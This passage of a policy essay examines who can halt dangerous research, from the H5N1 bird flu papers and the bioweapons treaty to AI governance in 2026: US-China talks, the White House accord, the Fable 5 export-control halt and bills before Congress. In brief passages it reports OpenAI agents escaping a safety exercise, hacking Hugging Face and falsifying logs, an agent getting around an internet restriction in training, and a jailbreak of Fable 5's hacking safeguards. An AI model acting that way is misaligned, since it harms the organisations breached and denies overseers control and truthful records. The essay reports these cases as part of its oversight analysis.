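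A halt also needs a rule for how it ends. Prolonging the discussion benefits developers if the halt expires automatically, and opponents if it continues until someone lifts it. Lawmakers could require a panel to report by a set date and a vote to follow soon afterwards.

### The bird flu papers

Scientists, officials and journal editors faced a decision about secrecy in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. The teams, which had American public funding, wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic and help health officials recognise the warning signs. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal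 *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main conclusions but withholding the details that would let someone repeat the work. It could only advise the journals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments so that people could discuss them.

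In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu researchers, in Geneva. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to give the missing details to everyone who needed them and no one else. At the end of March the advisory board examined revised versions and heard a classified briefing. It then reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

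The board may have been right to change its mind, since it had new information. But outsiders could not check whether it was right, because they could not see the unpublished papers or the intelligence. The board also became involved only after the teams had finished the experiments, when it was too late to ask whether anyone should do them. The researchers halted their work for a planned 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

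The US government considered that earlier question more openly in 2014. After a series of accidents at its own laboratories, it paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or easier to spread. People often call this "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers much harmless work. During the pause, the advisory board held public meetings, a consulting company studied the risks and benefits, and the philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote an ethical analysis.

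The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to require a special review of such experiments before it would fund them. It did not name the reviewers or publish their reviews. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the reviewers had approved new bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Two public health experts, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, objected that the government was keeping its reasons for accepting the risk secret.

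A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also ended funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern". The September deadline passed without a new policy. Trump also asked for a public source of information about this research at institutions that receive federal money, which would at least let people find out that an experiment exists.

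### Judging what one may not see

Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The bird flu methods posed one if they could have helped someone start a pandemic. Secrecy can create one too, because anyone who hears a public request to withhold two papers learns which papers are worth stealing.

People could debate the bird flu work without seeing the secret part, as they could with the 1918 flu genome that Kurzweil and Joy wanted withheld. They could ask whether the benefits justified the work, how secure the laboratories were and who would pay if the virus escaped. They needed to see the methods only to judge how much the papers would help an attacker or a health agency. There were no results to hide before the experiments began, which is another reason to hold the discussion early.

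For questions that do depend on secret material, a few lay people could have access to it. American courts already allow something similar, since jurors in an espionage trial can see classified documents without a security clearance. Security checks on panel members would make a lottery less representative, because they might exclude people with foreign relatives or a history of protest. The number of people matters as well. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of 12 does so is

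1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent, and for 150 people it is 78 per cent. This is the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. Twelve people keep a secret better than 150 but represent the country worse.

A panel of 150 could pick 12 of its own members to read the secret papers and advise the rest. The other 138 would have to trust them, but the 12 would have no research careers to protect. The 12 would still need experts on both sides to explain the papers.

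Published summaries can reach everyone, but whoever writes them decides what to leave out. A government could give one supporter and one critic full access, then ask both to sign a statement that the summary omits nothing likely to change a reader's mind. If the critic refused to sign, readers would know something was wrong, though not what it was. Governments could also release records after some years, as they do with many diplomatic papers, unless the records would still help someone make a weapon.

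### Secrets at AI companies

The flu researchers wanted to publish and officials asked them not to, but AI companies often want to keep their work secret for commercial reasons. Details of how a company trains a model could help criminals, but they could also help competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell why the company is withholding them. Companies should therefore have to show an independent body why a safety finding is too dangerous to publish, since they might otherwise claim that a merely embarrassing result is hazardous.

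People need to hear about accidents in particular. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, an AI platform. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face hack during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. To decide whether companies should be allowed to run such exercises, people need to know that the agents broke in, but they don't need to know how.

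Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the law to require companies to report AI incidents. He compares AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Air accident investigators publish the causes of a crash without revealing the engine's full design. AI investigators could publish what happened, who was harmed and what the company changed, and share the method of attack only with those who have to defend against it.

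### Whether restraint hands the lead to others

If only Americans voted on a worldwide danger, about 96 per cent of the people exposed to it would have no say. Nor could the vote stop companies elsewhere from going ahead. Opponents of restrictions rely on this second point, as Max More did in his reply to Joy:

1. If our country stops, its rivals will continue.
2. The rivals will then have the most powerful technology.
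3. That would be worse than continuing ourselves.
4. Therefore our country should not stop.

Leaders and experts in the United States and China have resisted a slowdown. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount." Gao and his fellow speakers were experts and did not announce government policy, although the Free Press Journal's headline calls them "Chinese leaders". Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

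The first premise may be true only because each side believes it of the other, as in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt. Whether the second is true depends on the size of the lead. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the lead were six months, the United States could in principle pause for a three-month panel and still be ahead afterwards. However, estimates of the lead in months are uncertain, and companies cannot restart at once. An American pause might also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models.

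The third premise depends on which danger people fear. If they fear that a rival will use AI as a weapon, it matters a great deal who has the best system. But a system that nobody can control could kill people whoever built it, so building it first would not protect them. Many people fear both dangers and have to judge which is greater.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The history of biological weapons offers evidence for both sides. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give them up without waiting for other countries, a decision Joy admired. Public anger contributed to the decision, but it came from a confidential review by officials. The year before, about 6,000 sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress began to examine the chemical and biological programmes more closely.

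The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries now belong to it, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

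In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had praised the Cambridge review board, at first found this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the day of the leak. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was to blame.

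The Soviet breach shows that a powerful country can cheat for many years on a treaty that has no inspections, and mislead even a capable scientist who investigates. It does not show that Nixon was wrong to give up biological weapons, because the Soviet Union never used its large lead in them to defeat the United States, which still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up AI would be a bigger sacrifice, because a country can use AI every day to make money and strengthen its armed forces.

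The Americans also failed to convince the Soviets that they had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. Inspections might have reassured both sides. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced them, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Inspections of AI companies would meet the same objections.

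### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. According to the White House statement in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

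The channel would need much preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Gong Ke thinks they also need a shared definition of an AI accident.

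On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. It is not clear whether they have. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. But in early December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

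Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for an hour, during which they also discussed trade, farming and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

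Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. The difference matters because a person who approves a thousand targets at once has decided very little. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to other weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

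These measures are worth having even though they do not limit how powerful an AI system either country may build. A hotline could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who meet regularly may come to trust each other enough to reach further agreements.

### Whether the public had any part

The published accounts of the talks mention no citizens' panel, consultation or vote in either country. Officials prepared the agreements and the two presidents approved them. The US Senate did not have to consent because the presidents did not sign a treaty. Americans voted in congressional elections that November, but those elections also covered every other national issue. American politicians also disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

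Diplomats need some privacy to negotiate, and the public can't help run a hotline during an emergency. But people could help decide beforehand which incidents are serious enough to report to the other government, and whether to tell the public too. American and Chinese panels could consider the same question separately and publish their answers. There is a small precedent in China, where the township of Zeguo held a Deliberative Poll in 2005 with James Fishkin's help. Randomly chosen residents ranked public works projects, and the local government followed their priorities. Chinese leaders probably wouldn't allow the same freedom on a question of national security.

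Even two perfectly free panels would leave out most of humanity. A European treaty, the Espoo Convention of 1991, offers a modest way to include foreigners. A country planning a project such as a nuclear power station must notify neighbouring countries that the project might seriously harm and let people there comment. A committee that oversees the treaty criticised Britain for not properly notifying its neighbours about a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point. The treaty does not let foreigners veto a project, and its list of projects does not include virus laboratories or the training of AI models. Governments could add them, but neither the United States nor China is a party to the treaty.

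## Who has the authority to stop a technology

Under the Espoo Convention, people in neighbouring countries may comment on a dangerous project but cannot stop it. Scientists, ethics commissions, churches and citizens' panels are usually in a similar position at home, where they give advice and somebody else decides. Turning their advice into a binding decision requires a rule about what each group does and whose view prevails when they disagree.

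### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes one such rule in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of the book *Deliberative Systems*. He starts from the fact that most people have jobs and little time to study policy. They cannot all master epidemiology, but they learn from everyday life what they value. He therefore wants citizens to choose society's "basic aims", which means the things they want for their own sake and how much of one they would give up for another. The work then passes along a chain:

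1. Parties and campaign groups assemble packages of aims and try to persuade people to support them.
2. Citizens choose between the packages by electing representatives.
3. Legislators bargain until a majority can agree on a law.
4. Officials carry out the law, using what experts know about which measures work.

Citizens might decide that no experiment at a virus laboratory may expose the neighbours to more than a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. Experts would then work out whether better filters would meet that limit or the laboratory had to move. If people cannot agree on the aim, a majority in the legislature decides, and scientists get no extra vote for their expertise.

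Christiano thinks this arrangement keeps citizens "in the driver's seat" as long as everyone further along the chain faithfully pursues the aims citizens chose, which he calls "a very big if". An expert who wants the experiment to go ahead can give a generous estimate of how well the filters work, and few voters would notice. In the same book, Mansbridge et al. suggest that parties and interest groups can help, because their experts look for mistakes made by the other side's experts. Such checking is harder with advanced AI, because many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

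The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises another objection. According to *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, she thinks the distinction between aims and means is misleading, because citizens have to justify laws and policies to one another as well as the aims behind them. Suppose a country wants to prevent an engineered epidemic. It could close some laboratories or let the police monitor everyone who buys genetic material. Both measures serve the same aim, but the second reduces people's privacy. Christiano could reply that privacy is itself one of the aims and that citizens should decide how much of it to give up. But they can hardly do so before they know which measures the experts are considering. Citizens therefore have to decide again when a new measure creates a new conflict between aims.

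### Alternating between analysis and discussion

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, proposed a process that returns to the public in this way. The process would alternate between analysis, which answers factual questions, and deliberation, in which people discuss what to ask and what the answers mean. The report argued that technical experts needed a dialogue with affected citizens, who may have essential information as well as strong views. It also cited an earlier review of the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, which called for the public to help plan a risk assessment and decide what it should cover (National Research Council).

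Suppose a city is considering a new virus laboratory. Analysts estimate how much virus could leak through the air vents. A resident asks what would happen if a technician caught the virus and took the bus home, and the analysts find that this risk is larger. The residents may then care more about a quarantine rule than about filters, so the analysts estimate how many infections the rule would prevent. A process like this would have let the Cumbrian farmers object to the fenced plots before the bentonite trials began.

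The participants do not have to agree, because the agency in charge makes the final decision. The model does not give the agency power to refuse permission, so it is most useful where the agency already has that power. Even then, an agency that has already made up its mind can hold many meetings without changing anything. The evidence that the model improves decisions is also limited. The National Research Council admitted that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there were no clear definitions of success. It accepted that concerns about the cost were legitimate, and advised organisers to match the process to the needs of each decision (National Research Council).

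### Requiring both experts and the public to agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give experts and the public a veto each. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" nine months later asked only for the means to slow development down.

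The signatories of the call to ban AI superintelligence were unusually varied. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Religious leaders signed too, and the Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. People who agree on little else evidently share this worry, but a petition cannot show how common it is. The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe or never built. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi adds that only 5 per cent supported the status quo.

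The Statement does not name anyone to certify a scientific consensus. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent, so there was clearly no consensus on safety then. If the most worried researchers later left the field, a vote among those who remained would show more confidence, even though nobody had learned anything new about safety. An international scientific body could certify a consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. But governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, which gives them some influence over what counts as agreed.

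"Strong public buy-in" could mean high support in a poll or approval by a referendum, a legislature or a citizens' panel, and these could give different answers. It is also unclear whether support in one country would be enough.

Whoever interprets these conditions would therefore have much of the authority to decide. This would be a serious fault in a law, but the Statement is a short petition, and a legislature could fill in the details later. The organisers say they wanted to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

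### Why the default matters

When experts and the public disagree, nobody breaks the deadlock, so the existing rule stays in force. Under the Statement, that rule would be a ban. Giving each group a veto over restrictions instead would let development continue unless both wanted to stop it.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that experts and the public each have a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe system, and an 80 per cent chance of correctly approving a safe one. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

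| | Banned unless both approve | Allowed unless both object |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe system goes ahead | 1% | 19% |
| A safe system does not go ahead | 36% | 4% |

The people and their judgement are the same in both columns. Making a ban the default prevents most of the disasters but also blocks many more safe systems.

Which default is better depends on how common unsafe systems are and how bad each mistake is. If one system in 20 is unsafe, a default ban reduces the chance of an unsafe release by 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 for each system considered. It increases the chance of wrongly blocking a safe one by 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.304. The ban is therefore the better default if an unsafe release is more than

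0.304 / 0.009 ≈ 34

times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe system. Someone who fears extinction will easily accept that, while someone who fears only faulty software will not.

The real difference between the defaults is probably smaller, because the public gets much of its information from the experts. If both groups always made the same mistakes, a second veto would add nothing. A society can also reconsider a system it has wrongly blocked, whereas it may be unable to undo a disaster. But if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without first building something close to it, a ban on development could prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to lift the ban.

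### Who can halt AI today

At the end of 2026, American law still lets companies build more powerful AI unless someone acts to stop them. The table compares the main ways of doing so in the United States and Europe:

| Arrangement | Who can order a halt | On whose evidence | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Company executives | Their own staff | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Company executives | Staff and outside evaluators | None |
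| White House accord | Company executives, with oversight by the board | Staff and an auditor the company hires | None |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Whatever officials find convincing | None beyond electing the president |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Company documents, official tests and independent experts | Elects members of the European Parliament; civil society groups can advise |
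| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly the company | Mainly the company's own disclosures | Elects state legislators and can read what companies publish |

Companies have sometimes stopped work voluntarily. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI then paused other training and many uses of its most capable models.

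The companies paused their work faster than any legislature or citizens' panel could have stopped it, and they presumably lost money by doing so. But the executives who stopped the work also decide when it is safe to resume, and they rely mainly on their own employees to tell them.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first proposal and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An evaluator might notice a danger that employees had missed or had been reluctant to mention. But an evaluator with no power to stop the work can only warn the company, or the public if the contract allows it.

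In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had called for qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. It counts in his favour that he proposed giving someone the power to overrule him, but strict rules could also protect a large company from smaller rivals. According to Lawfare, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 mostly avoid this by applying certain requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although some start-ups deny that the exemption spares them.

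### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, appoint a team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own outside assessor and, to a large extent, the testing method.

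The accord became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. People will be able to check whether the companies meet these deadlines. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who finds a dangerous model cannot order the company to switch it off.

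The public might have some influence through the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that Trump created in October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It only consults these groups, and is free to ignore their advice.

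### The halt of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can remove an AI model from use without a new law. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, he demanded that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

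The order relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this is the first time the US is known to have used those powers in this way. Officials were apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* cites a report that researchers at Amazon had alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

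The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Fortune (2026) says the government is restricting and selectively releasing advanced models "with few rules or transparency".

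The June order was faster than a new law and more forceful than a voluntary accord. If Fable 5 was dangerous, the speed was valuable. But outsiders could not judge the danger, because they could not see the government's evidence and a tip from another AI company may reflect commercial interests as well as concern about safety. Lutnick answers to an elected president, but the next presidential election was more than two years away. The order covered only access to finished models, so Anthropic could continue training new ones.

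### European and state laws

The EU AI Act provides a clearer procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can require documents from a company and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel can alert it to dangers. If the Commission finds it necessary, it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

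Europeans elected the parliament that helped to pass the Act, but they have no direct vote on whether the Commission should take action against a model. The Act also exempts most research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory, perhaps to design the next one, largely outside the Commission's control.

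The American state laws rely more on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Decoder describes both this act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills and notes that Anthropic supported them. Disclosure helps journalists, voters and other states see what is going wrong, and a company may behave better when it has to put its safety promises in writing. But neither measure requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. Amodei now thinks transparency alone is not enough.

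### What Congress is considering

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give the federal government a clear power to block AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could block a model's release, and officials could limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities.
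- The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and his colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, those tasks would be about 23 times as long by the end of that delay.

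A further proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and cover only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

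Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which experts and the public could lift only by persuading Congress to change the law. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that this would give Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). In effect, he wants a halt to be the default while legislators deliberate, as it was in Cambridge in 1976.

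Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass many laws but not to override a veto from Trump, who opposes most restrictions. If everyone voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans might have to join the Democrats. The president's veto favours the companies because the law currently allows development to continue, but it could also protect a ban that was already law.

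### The case for elected legislatures

Despite these obstacles, legislatures have a good claim to make the final decision. Voters can remove legislators, but not scientists, bishops or company directors. Legislators can also weigh the danger of a technology against other things people care about, such as jobs and medical treatment, and negotiate a compromise. A single-subject citizens' panel does not have to find the money for its proposals. Courts can enforce a law against people who never agreed with it, and a later legislature can correct it.

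Legislatures can take advice from the other groups without giving up this authority. Parliament turned much of the Warnock Committee's advice into law, and Cambridge's elected councillors did the same with their review board's advice. An election is a crude way to learn what people think about one technology, so a legislature has good reason to consult a panel as well.

One objection is that companies can buy influence. Mansbridge et al. warn that wealth damages public debate most when it affects many parts of the debate at once, by funding election campaigns, media companies, interest groups and university research. In AI, the political fund Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund soon began campaigning against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who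 had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation.

It is better for both sides to have money than for only one to have it, but the argument is still mostly among companies and their investors, and people who might die in an accident have no fund of comparable size. Taking the decision away from legislators would not solve this, because companies can also lobby officials, hire scientists and sponsor citizens' panels. Legislators at least have to vote in public, so people can compare their votes with the donations they receive.

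The other main objection is that legislators do not understand the technology. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, to help with this. Six senators and six members of the House oversaw it, split equally between the parties. Its staff wrote about 750 reports, which generally set out several options and left Congress to choose between them. This was close to Christiano's division of labour. In 1993, for example, the office estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax sprayed from an aircraft near Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. An estimate like this helps legislators see what is at stake and leaves them to decide which restrictions to adopt.

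After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Critics thought it duplicated other organisations' work and took too long to produce reports, often more than a year. Such delays would be a more serious problem today, since a report on AI can go out of date in months. But without such an office, legislators depend more on lobbyists and company employees to explain the technology. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, has partly filled the gap with a science and technology team that it expanded in 2019.

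The loss of the office shows that an adviser who depends on a legislature for money may not outlast a change of majority. It is not evidence that elected legislatures are incapable of understanding technology, because Congress chose to close the office. Britain, by contrast, has an expert body that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. But according to Mondaq, the institute has no regulatory authority and cannot demand access to the models, and existing regulators may lack technical expertise and money. A parliamentary committee has recommended a new independent body with legal powers to investigate companies and punish those that break the rules.

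Congress could restore its own source of advice more easily. It never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it would only have to fund the office again.
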